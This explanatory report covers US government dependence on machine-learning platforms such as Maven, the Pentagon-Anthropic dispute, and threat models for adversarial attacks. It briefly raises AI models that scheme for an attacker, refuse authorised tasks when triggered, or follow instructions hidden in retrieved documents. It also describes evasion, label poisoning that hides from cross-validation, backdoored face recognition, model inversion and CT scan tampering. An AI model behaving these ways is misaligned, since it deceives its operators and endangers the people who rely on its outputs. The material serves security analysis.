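# Government reliance on machine learning analytics and the risk from adversaries

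## What machine learning analytics does for a government agency

Machine learning analytics uses trained statistical models to turn large volumes of raw data into findings that officials can act on. A single procedure of this kind, called an analytic, might mark the ships in a satellite photograph, score a tax return for audit, rank shipping containers for inspection or summarise a stack of reports. Agencies usually run many analytics together on a platform, which is software that joins the data feeds, models and screens in one system.

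Agencies want machine learning analytics mainly because of the volume of data they handle. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US military and intelligence services, expects its data to as much as triple within five to ten years, according to its undated web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Analysts cannot open every image, so models sort the images first and send alerts about those that seem to contain something of interest.

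### How a model learns from examples

Most models that sort imagery are trained by supervised learning. People collect examples, called training data, and label each one with the correct answer. For a truck detector, the examples are pieces of satellite images and the labels are words such as "truck", "bus" or "empty road". A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's answers on the examples match the labels as closely as possible. The parameters then encode a rule for recognising trucks that nobody wrote down. That rule can depend on anything that happened to appear with trucks in the examples, including the colour of the soil.

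A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its raw output is usually a confidence score for each class. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kegelmeyer, 2023), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories (a US nuclear weapons laboratory), describes an inspection model that gives one item scores of 0.69 for "defect", 0.15 for "camera defect", 0.11 for "not a defect" and 0.05 for "white defect". A platform may show only the class with the highest score, or show a detection only when its score passes a threshold that somebody chose. A score of 0.69 does not by itself mean that the model is right 69 times in 100. The agency has to check separately whether the scores match the real rate of correct answers.

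Developers estimate how well a classifier will perform by keeping some labelled examples, called held-out test data, out of training. They might set aside 2,000 of 10,000 labelled pictures, train the model on the other 8,000, and count how many of the 2,000 it classifies correctly. Testing on the training pictures would overstate the model's accuracy, because training may have fitted its parameters to chance details of those pictures.

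Cross-validation produces a similar estimate from the training data alone. The developers split the 8,000 pictures into, for example, five parts of 1,600. They train on four parts, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used once for testing. The estimate is the average of the five accuracies. Kegelmeyer (2017), in *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning*, notes that practitioners normally treat this figure as a useful but slightly optimistic guide to accuracy on later data. With both methods, though, the test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures, and the same people labelled them.

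### One satellite image, from orbit to decision

Take a picture of a road with ten trucks parked beside it.

An image may come from a government satellite or a company's. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and runs US spy satellites, also buys commercial imagery. NRO (2022) announced contracts with BlackSky, Maxar and Planet worth billions of dollars over a decade, and NRO (2026) added three more companies to widen its access to optical, radio-frequency and hyperspectral data, the last of which comes from sensors that split light into many narrow bands. Maxar Intelligence now trades as Vantor, as ExecutiveBiz's *Vantor Lands NGA Luno B Contract for AI Change Detection* notes, and Vantor (2026) claims that the web platform it operates for NGA gives more than 1.2 million government users access to imagery and maps. The satellite operator and the delivery service can therefore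 both affect the imagery that users receive. People on the ground can also affect it without access to any computer, by covering trucks with netting or parking plywood copies somewhere else.

A detection model then marks each region of the picture that it classifies as a vehicle and gives it a score. NGA has run such models under the name NGA Maven, although the Pentagon ordered its AI office in a March 2026 letter to take over oversight of Maven, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. NGA also buys detections from contractors. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) describes a contract under which Maxar finds aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars in imagery that comes partly from its own satellites.

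The detection model learns from data that people have labelled. NGA (2024) said that Maven's algorithms "rely heavily on robust data labeling" and invited bids for up to $708 million of labelling work over as many as seven years. Enabled Intelligence, a five-year-old company, won the contract, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). Some labels also come from inside the agency. NGA wants to convert more of its analysts' recorded observations into labels and feed more of their corrections back to the models, so an analyst's mistake this year can enter the training data next year. The labelling firm, the analysts, the developers and whoever supplied the training pictures all have some influence over what the model later classifies as a truck.

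The next step is fusion, in which the platform joins the detections to other records about the same place and time. In Maven Smart System, the platform that the contractor Palantir supplies to the US military, those records include satellite intelligence, readiness reports from friendly units and social media posts, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). A phone video of the trucks, posted that morning, might appear beside the ten detections and seem to confirm them. The records come from many sources, and anyone with an account can post on social media, so a person who sets out ten decoys can also post the video.

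A language model may then write the summary. Developers train this kind of program on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly, starting from the text it receives. Its training ended before this morning's reports existed and probably never included the agency's classified files. Platforms therefore use retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and copies the best matches into the model's input alongside the instructions.

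In *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, sources told the BBC that defence officials used Maven to organise satellite imagery and drone footage, and that the data then went into Anthropic's language model, Claude, and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs that they passed up the chain of command.

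An outside AI company supplies the language model, and the supplier can change. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic after a dispute over safeguards. Palantir's chief technology officer says the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models (ones whose parameters anybody can download) such as Nvidia's (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Accounts of the timing seem to conflict. A senior Pentagon official said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), but the BBC's sources said the department used Claude for intelligence work until about a week before it announced in October that it had stopped, so an outsider cannot say with confidence which company's model wrote a given brief that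 summer.

Palantir also adds prompts, the standing instructions sent with a request, and built some of them using Anthropic's Claude, according to two people cited in CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. So the AI company and the contractor both shape the summary. Anyone who wrote a document that retrieval selects can also shape it, because the model receives documents and instructions together as text.

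Analysts see the result on a screen. Breaking Defense reports that Maven Smart System puts everything into a single interface, where military planners choose which datasets to see and can even write their own display tools. The designer of a display decides what it leaves out. Kegelmeyer imagines a system that tells friend from foe using five classes: enemy tank, enemy truck, friendly tank, friendly truck and a bus full of schoolchildren. The words "enemy tank" on the screen could stand for a score of 0.7 for the tank and zero for the bus, or 0.4 for the tank and 0.2 for the bus, so an analyst who sees only the words can't tell which scores the system gave.

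In the last step, a person decides what to do. The decision may be minor, such as pointing another satellite at the road or updating a map after a flood, or it may be to launch a military strike. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to The News International. But an official who works from a one-page brief may never open the original picture, and the approval then depends on every component between the satellite and the brief.

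### The two assumptions of supervised learning

According to Kegelmeyer's 2017 essay, classic supervised learning assumes that new data will resemble the training data and that the training labels are correct.

The data a model is used on can easily differ from the data it was trained on. A detector trained on summer pictures of desert roads may do badly on the same roads under snow, and a held-out test won't reveal the problem if the held-out pictures were also taken in summer. Kegelmeyer notes that researchers have long known that it is unreliable to assume the two sets of data are alike. They have put a lot of work into methods that handle slow change in the data or adapt a model to a new setting.

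He suspects that people are less aware of the need for true labels. A tired worker may click the wrong class or mistake a decoy for a truck. Objects in satellite images often can't be checked in person, so the "ground truth" is one person's interpretation of a picture. If the held-out pictures are mislabeled in the same way, a model can score well by reproducing the mistakes. Cross-validation can miss these errors too, as Kegelmeyer showed by deliberately tampering with labels.

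Language models fit this scheme loosely. For most of their training, the next word of an existing text serves as the label, so no labelling firm is involved at that stage. The text can still be false, and an agency's documents can differ considerably from the training text.

### Ordinary error and deliberate error

Everything described in the last few paragraphs can go wrong without anyone intending it. Sensors produce noise, haze blurs images, and data drift as the seasons change and armies buy new trucks. Kegelmeyer writes that national security work also faces "adversaries who seek to sap, even suborn, that analysis", and he treats their existence as one of the field's defining features. These adversaries study the methods in use and produce data to defeat them.

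If a detector misses 5% of trucks and each miss is independent, the chance that it misses all ten trucks by the road is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. The true chance is higher because misses are not fully independent. Haze can cover ten trucks at once, for example, though it is no more likely to cover an important convoy than any other. But if the owner of the trucks finds a netting pattern that the detector reads as bushes, the same pattern can hide all ten. Missing those ten trucks in a test set of 10,000 vehicles would lower the measured accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage from someone who chooses where the errors fall, even though it is a fair guide to the damage from noise.

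When drift lowers a model's accuracy, an agency's usual remedy is to collect recent pictures, label them and retrain the model. Retraining is also less reliable if an adversary has staged some of those pictures, because it may teach the model what the adversary wants it to learn. It is hard to tell whether an adversary is responsible, since a sudden drop in detections could mean new camouflage or just a new camera.

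None of this requires a bug. Kegelmeyer separates algorithmic weaknesses from flaws in hardware and software. The netting exploits an algorithmic weakness, since the code runs as its programmer intended but gives the wrong answer. However, Fatima observes in *Safeguarding AI*, a primer for policymakers from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, that attacks on machine learning have often come from controlled settings such as academic research, and that altering a live data stream is difficult in practice.

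Computer security specialists classify the harm an adversary can do as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Kegelmeyer's slides contain an example of each, though not under these names.

Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. Suppose an attacker knows the name of a person in a face recognition system but has never seen the person's face. The attacker submits an image, reads the system's score for that name, and repeatedly makes small changes to the image, keeping those that raise the score. In Kegelmeyer's illustration, the score climbs from 0.10 to 0.85, and by then the image resembles the private training photograph.

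Integrity means that data and outputs are what they should be and that nobody has improperly altered them. Irad Zehavi and Adi Shamir, whom Kegelmeyer cites, edited the parameters of a face recognition network. The network remained 99.35% accurate overall but identified new pictures of Morgan Freeman as Scarlett Johansson 91.51% of the time.

Availability means the system delivers its answer when people need it. Some neural networks save time by stopping early on easy inputs, and an attacker can craft inputs that prevent the early stop, so the answer is correct but late. Kegelmeyer calls this a niche attack on a niche method. Jamming a satellite link would delay the answer just as well without involving machine learning.

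## Why agencies have come to depend on these platforms

The harm from a late or wrong answer depends on what the agency can still do without the system. Some officials could work as before without the platform, but others have arranged their staff and deadlines around its output and would get through only a fraction of their work without it.

### Use, reliance and dependence

An agency uses a tool when its staff have access to it and sometimes open it. It relies on the tool when a different output could lead the agency to a different decision. It depends on the tool when it could not do the task at the required scale or pace without it.

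An agency depends on a platform if it can process its required daily workload with the platform but not without it. Buying the software increases how much the agency can process with it, but doesn't change the required workload or how much the agency could process without it. An agency that was already keeping up becomes dependent only later, when its leaders raise the required workload to match what the software can handle, or when experienced staff leave and the agency can no longer keep up without it.

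Pentagon staff mostly use GenAI.mil, the department's office chatbot portal, without depending on it. The portal already offered Google's Gemini when officials announced on August 31 that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT were joining it, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a product they haven't run through AI at least once. Another said that a job that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with Claude, because the portal can't reach the official's inbox or build agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). The first official's rule makes the chatbot compulsory, but the team could still write its memos without it if the portal went down for a week. An office could not do this if it had cut its staff on the assumption that every four-hour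 job now takes 20 minutes.

An agency can rely on a model to look for benefits fraud without being dependent on it. An office might receive 200,000 unemployment claims a month and have 40 investigators who can each examine 60, or 2,400 in total. If a model scores every claim and the investigators examine the 2,400 with the highest scores, the office pays the other 197,600 without an investigator looking at them, so a fraudster needs only a low score to avoid investigation.

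Without the model, the investigators could follow tips or pick claims at random. They would still examine 2,400 claims a month but would probably find less fraud. But if the legislature required the office to screen every claim before paying it, the office would depend on the model, because screening by hand would take more than 3,300 investigators.

Military users of Maven Smart System clearly rely on its output to make decisions about strikes. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the Pentagon's public demonstrations. A user selects a target that a model has detected, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result. Whether commanders could do without the platform depends on how many targets a day they want to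 strike, and how many they could strike with their earlier methods.

### The argument from volume

The case for these platforms starts from the premise that data grow faster than the number of people who can review them. According to CSIS, drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. In 2022 Maxar's chief technology officer told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. At that rate, Maxar's customers would need about 31,000 analysts to keep up.

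Maxar sells automated detection, so it has a commercial reason to stress the number, which presumably includes many pictures of empty land and sea. An agency only needs to examine the imagery that bears on its questions. Still, if one picture in a hundred mattered, reviewing those pictures would take 310 analysts for one company's satellites, and someone would first have to identify them. The premise seems sound for imagery, but it is weaker for an agency with a few thousand documents a month.

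The next premise is that automated sorting scales. Once developers have trained a model, running it on another million pictures takes little besides computer time. But analysts have to review the alerts. Suppose a model examines a million image tiles a day, 1,000 of which contain a military vehicle. If it flags 95% of those tiles and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, analysts receive 950 real alerts and 9,990 false ones. That leaves them about one ninetieth of the tiles to look at. If the volume of imagery then triples, so do the alerts, to nearly 33,000 a day. The agency has to hire more analysts, raise the alert threshold and miss more vehicles, or spend less time on each alert.

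These two premises explain why an agency would want the software, but not why it would come to depend on it. The agency could keep its old staff and use the time saved to check the alerts more carefully. The last premise is that managers and commanders choose instead to rebuild staffing and pace around the sorter. They have reason to, since a smaller staff is cheaper and an army that picks targets slowly may lose to one that picks them quickly. After some years, the choice is hard to reverse because the people who knew the old method have moved to other jobs.

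### What the Maven figures measure

Figures that CSIS collected are the best public evidence that the US military has rebuilt its work in this way. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version of Maven Smart System in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the US military's targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before the platform existed.

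If commanders now expect 1,000 targets in a day and staff their cells with dozens of people, they depend on Maven by the definition above. However, the comparison with 2003 is between an exercise and a real war, in which a targeting cell has to cope with an enemy that hides, jams and moves, and with commanders who change their minds. The 1,000 targets are from a real war, but planners can spend months preparing target lists before a war starts, and a first-day count combines those targets with any that analysts found that day.

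The number of users is even less certain. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir claims that the user base has doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS doubled 20,000 twice to estimate that Maven now has roughly 80,000 users. If the count had doubled every nine months instead, it would have reached about 50,000 after a year. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of reliance, because some users may log in only once a month to look at a map.

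None of these figures measures accuracy. That would require knowing what share of the detections were real military objects, what share of real objects the models missed, and how often a strike hit something other than what the analysts believed was there. The count of 1,000 struck targets would be the same whether five were mistakes or 200. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour and notes that analysts validate the models' labels, but it gives no error rates.

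The figures also don't separate the effect of machine learning from that of ordinary software. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that before these technologies his people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. If joining the data let analysts spend half their time on analysis, they would do almost 17 times as much of it without any machine learning. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that image detection had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster, but CSIS doesn't explain how anyone measured this.

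The distinction matters when planning for an attack because an agency that stops trusting its detection models can switch them off and keep the joined data, which may be most of the benefit. If it loses the whole platform, it loses the joined data as well.

### What civilian agencies report

The most complete count of government AI use outside the military is the inventory that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, collects from federal agencies each year. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most, with 447, up from 271 a year earlier. NASA reported 425 and the Department of Veterans Affairs 367.

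These counts cover use and planned use, and they don show which agencies could still do the work by hand. They include plans and pilots, and many of the entries had not reached deployment. Agencies marked 445 of the 3,611 entries, about 12%, as high-impact, a label that requires minimum risk-management practices. OMB applies it where an AI output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, which is close to reliance as defined here. Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445, including a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for its call centres.

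GovExec reports that the number of use cases has grown 105% since 2024, from 1,757. Other accounts start from 2,133, which makes the growth 69%. The baselines seem to differ because OMB first published a consolidated list for 2024 in December of that year, then enlarged it soon afterwards as late entries came in. Growth is fast from either baseline, but the total has more than doubled only from the smaller one.

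The bigger problem is that the inventory covers the part of government that probably depends least on these platforms. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to report to it, and other agencies may leave out their national security uses. It therefore omits Maven Smart System, NGA's detection models, and any national security work the Justice Department does beyond the 314 use cases it reported.

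In the inventory, agencies also listed a version of Microsoft's Copilot in 102 use cases and Anthropic's Claude in 25, mostly at the State Department and Health and Human Services. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Connecting a model to a classified system takes a lot of work, so the department had no ready substitute when it fell out with the company. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who later admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". Vincent reports that Michael also called this a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the one model might have fallen behind its rivals.

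Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

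On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a company out of defence work as a potential saboteur. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude on those terms. The first threat treats Anthropic as a danger and the second treats it as essential, but together they make more sense if the department needed Claude and could not accept the company's restrictions.

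Anthropic refused. On February 27 Hegseth announced the risk designation and a six-month phase-out, and Trump issued his order to all agencies. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

The Pentagon holds that a supplier must not have a veto over lawful military operations. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as saying on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that a company with such terms is a risk to a supply chain full of weapons makers. That list is broader than the two restrictions that Lin found still in dispute. Thayer (2026) makes the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sides with the Pentagon. He argues that when a military operation cannot proceed without a supplier,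 any control the supplier keeps over lawful uses makes the operation less certain.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake would cause, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He also said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

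The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic could interfere with a model the military was already running. Lin found that it could not. The restrictions were purely contractual, the company could not directly see how the department used Claude, and the government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On August 27 she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

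The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on September 25 in a separate case about a parallel designation under a different statute. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that two of the three judges held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse authorised tasks. They had no reason to doubt the company's motives but considered them irrelevant. By then the government had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send out updates, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

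The findings about access are compatible, because a company that cannot access a deployed model still decides how the next version will behave. The same is true of OpenAI, Google and xAI, so replacing Anthropic leaves the department exposed to the same kind of influence from different companies.

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors that built products on Claude risk breaching their contracts or losing service. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The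 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20.

Replacing Claude took longer than the planned six months, which ended in late August. In early October, more than five weeks after that deadline, a spokesperson told MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*) that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Michael made a narrower claim on CNBC in November. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not doing so for "sort of war activities", for supply chain activities or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker. His answer doesn't rule out some use elsewhere in the department, though he may only have been speaking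 loosely.

The episode is mixed evidence of dependence on one supplier. The department kept using Claude in a war after calling its maker a security risk, which suggests that stopping at once would have caused it considerable difficulty. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed these models are "not just plug and play", according to MyJoyOnline.

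However, the department did replace Claude in a little over seven months, with a war going on for part of that time. Michael says Maven's users prefer the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and find Grok faster than both. He has an interest in saying so, and he gave Vincent no measurements, so how the change affected the quality of the work is unknown. The evidence fits a department that depended on Claude for some months and now depends on having a language model from any company.

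Keeping several models connected should shorten the gap in service the next time a supplier drops out or an attacker compromises a model. But the department also has more models to secure and test, and instructions written for one model may not work as well with another.

### Lock-in to the platform

The Pentagon kept Maven Smart System throughout the dispute. Palantir describes its software as model-agnostic, meaning that a customer can change the language model and keep everything else. The rest is much harder to replace. It includes connections to well over a hundred data sources, the steps by which staff propose and approve targets, and the habits of tens of thousands of users. Supplier lock-in occurs when switching costs so much that a customer stays even when it would prefer another product. Palantir's position in the Pentagon looks closer to lock-in than Anthropic's ever was.

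The Pentagon has deepened its commitment to Maven. In May 2024 it signed a five-year contract for the platform worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*. He wanted the change complete by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, said this status is as permanent as a program can get.

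There is a practical case for making Maven a program of record. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown, told DefenseScoop that the military services don't organise training and maintenance for a system until it has that status, and that Maven had lacked formal training for this reason. She also thinks Maven grew so quickly because it had so little structure, and she worries that the new status will slow its improvement. If she is right about training, thousands of people were relying on the platform before the services had arranged to teach them how to use it.

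How far the lock-in goes will depend on what the Pentagon does with the platform next. Feinberg's order is part of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), a plan to connect all of the military's sensors, weapons and commanders. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a platform for sharing intelligence differs fundamentally from one for commanding forces. Staff using an intelligence platform develop targets and hand them to other people for review, whereas on a command platform they could do the targeting itself. If Palantir makes Maven the military's main command platform, the official said, that "would lock them in for a decade". The Pentagon declined to say whether it intends this.

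CSIS reports that NATO allies also use Maven Smart System, which makes them dependent on a foreign company subject to the laws and orders of a government they don't control. The US government has just shown that it can order a language model out of American military systems within months, for reasons unrelated to any ally. The platform also includes a tool that tracks US rules on disclosure to foreign partners, processes requests and automatically sends partners the intelligence they are allowed to see. An allied headquarters that uses this intelligence for planning therefore depends on American disclosure decisions as well as on Palantir's software.

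## How a threat model describes the adversary

A threat model is a written description of the adversary that a system has to withstand. Kegelmeyer wants it to cover at least the adversary's goal, knowledge, capabilities, costs and strategy. Knowledge is what the adversary knows about the model and its data, and capabilities are what the adversary can observe or change. Costs include money, time and the risk of getting caught, along with any limits the adversary has to respect. The strategy is how the adversary plans to use that knowledge and those capabilities to reach the goal.

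Calling a platform secure makes little sense without a description of the adversary. A truck detector that works well despite camouflage netting may fail completely against someone who can edit its training labels. Kegelmeyer suggests spending 1% of a project's initial budget on writing the description, which would be $100,000 for a $10 million platform.

### How the five fields expose bad assumptions

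Kegelmeyer described the threat model for most of the early research on evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. The attacker wanted to make an image classifier give a wrong answer, knew every parameter, could run the model at will, and could change any pixel by any amount as long as a person would not notice.

The attacker's strategy was gradient descent, which uses the model's parameters to calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the answer, makes the most useful changes, and repeats. If x is the image, δ is the set of changes and f(x) is the class the model assigns, the attacker looks for the smallest δ for which f(x + δ) is the wrong class. These papers measured the size of δ by its l2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

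To hide its trucks this way, a foreign army would need the parameters of a classified detector. It would also have to change pixels after the satellite had taken the picture, probably from inside the agency's network. With that access, it could replace the whole picture with an older one. The l2 norm is also an odd measure of cost. Changing one pixel by 100 brightness levels gives a norm of 100, and so does changing 10,000 pixels by one level each, but neither costs the army any money.

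Researchers still have a good reason to study such a powerful attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2), explains that researchers assume the attacker has full knowledge mainly to test systems against the worst case. It is a mistake to read the success rate from such a test as a forecast of what a real army could do.

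Kegelmeyer's contrasting example is the attack on hospital scans in *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019). The attacker's goal is to have a particular patient misdiagnosed with lung cancer. The attacker knows what healthy and cancerous scans look like but needs no knowledge of any diagnostic model. The capability is intercepting images inside the hospital, and the main effort is planting malware or a device there. The strategy is to cut a small block out of the scan, have a generative model fill it with a realistic tumour, and paste it back before the radiologist sees it.

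The researchers ran experiments to check the doubtful fields. In a covert trial break-in, they connected a device to a CT scanner in a working hospital and intercepted and altered its scans. They then gave three radiologists 70 tampered scans and 30 authentic ones. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and declared 94% of those with removed tumours healthy. After the researchers told them about the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed tumours. A leading screening model misdiagnosed every tampered scan.

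Kegelmeyer thinks this attack has been proven realistic. The trial covered one hospital and three radiologists, but it tested the access the attack depends on. Mirsky and colleagues also name possible attackers, such as a state trying to push a candidate out of an election or a policyholder faking an injury for an insurance payout.

### Goals: degrading a model or steering it

In his 2017 essay, Kegelmeyer divides adversaries' goals into three types. A quality attack makes a good analytic look bad on its training data, so that the agency shelves it or wastes months trying to fix it. A confidence attack makes a bad analytic look good, so that the agency deploys it. Evasion makes the analytic give a particular result for particular future inputs, such as no alert for one convoy.

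NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks on predictive models by whether they violate availability, integrity or privacy. A confidence attack belongs mostly under availability, which Vassilev and colleagues define to include both timely and reliable access. A quality attack fits there more loosely, because the agency itself decides to give up a useful analytic. Kegelmeyer's terms were made to distinguish an agency that knows its model is bad from one that doesn't, and NIST's three properties don't capture that difference.

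Evasion as Kegelmeyer defines it is an integrity violation, but NIST uses the word only for altering an input to a finished model. Kegelmeyer also counts shaping the model in advance so that it gives the wrong result for the input, which NIST classes as poisoning. NIST's privacy category, for attacks that reveal a model's parameters or training data, has no equivalent among the three goals. For generative models, NIST adds a misuse category for attempts to get around a developer's safeguards.

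In *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with advanced AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) divide attacks more simply, into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or slower, while subversion makes it advance the attacker's interests. Their examples of subversion include a steady political bias, a drone that works normally until it sees a certain marker and then refuses to engage, and a model that schemes for the attacker without needing a trigger. They judged that models at the time were not yet capable of such scheming. Wendt, in *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, uses "subversion" differently, for attacks that alter a model while developers are building it.

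Banerjee and Aarne expect sabotage to be fairly easy to detect, because benchmarks and monitoring would show the drop in performance. This holds only if the attacker has not also corrupted the test data. Kegelmeyer tampered with 100 of the 500 training labels in a product inspection dataset, working through one group of similar items at a time. Real accuracy fell to about 60%, but cross-validation on the tampered data still showed about 90%. A separate test set with untampered labels would have revealed the drop.

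A model that an adversary has steered can pass even a test that the adversary hasn't tampered with, because missing every example of one rare object, such as the ten hidden trucks, barely lowers the average accuracy.

### Levels of access to the model

An attacker with full ("white-box") access knows the model's parameters, and usually its design and training data, and can use them to calculate which changes to an input will cause errors. An agency that builds on an open-weight model gives attackers much of this knowledge, although further training may change how the agency's version behaves.

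Query-only, or black-box, access lets the attacker submit inputs and see outputs. If the model returns a score for every class, the attacker can see whether each small change to the input helped. If it returns only the most likely class, which Kegelmeyer calls a "strict" black box, the attacker has to search for the point where the answer changes. Vassilev and colleagues write that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Sending that many to a commercial web service is easy, but an attacker who had to file 1,000 false benefit claims would probably attract attention.

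An attacker with no access to the target model can train a substitute on similar data, use full knowledge of the substitute to devise an attack, and hope the attack also works on the target. It often does, apparently because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes, but the attacker can't confirm in advance that it will.

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a 2023 survey of 271 AI practitioners, found that outsiders' access to models and training data is often restricted, so research tends to assume attackers have more access than they do. But all six types of attack it covered were possible in some real settings. The survey also looked mainly at public access, and someone who breaks into the network may get much more.

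### Three adversaries compared

The table fills in the five fields for three hypothetical adversaries: a foreign military hiding missile launchers from an imagery model, an insider at a company that labels training pictures, and a fraud ring whose claims go through a benefits model.

| | Foreign military | Labelling insider | Fraud ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | No alert for its launchers before it uses them | A detector that misses one type of vehicle but passes its tests | Payment of false claims |
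| Knowledge | Satellite schedules and the general type of detector, but no parameters | The labelling instructions and perhaps how supervisors check the work | The claim form, the published rules and the fate of its earlier claims |
| Capabilities | Can change what is on the ground, but cannot edit pixels or query the model | Can change the labels on assigned pictures | Can choose what its own claims contain and see which ones the office pays |
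| Costs | Covers, decoys and crew time, and the loss of a launcher if the disguise fails | Little money, but dismissal or prison if caught | Stolen identities, weeks of waiting and the risk of prosecution |
| Strategy | Try covers against a substitute detector, then use the ones that work from several angles | Mislabel the chosen vehicle consistently across similar pictures | File small batches, see what gets through, then file many similar claims |

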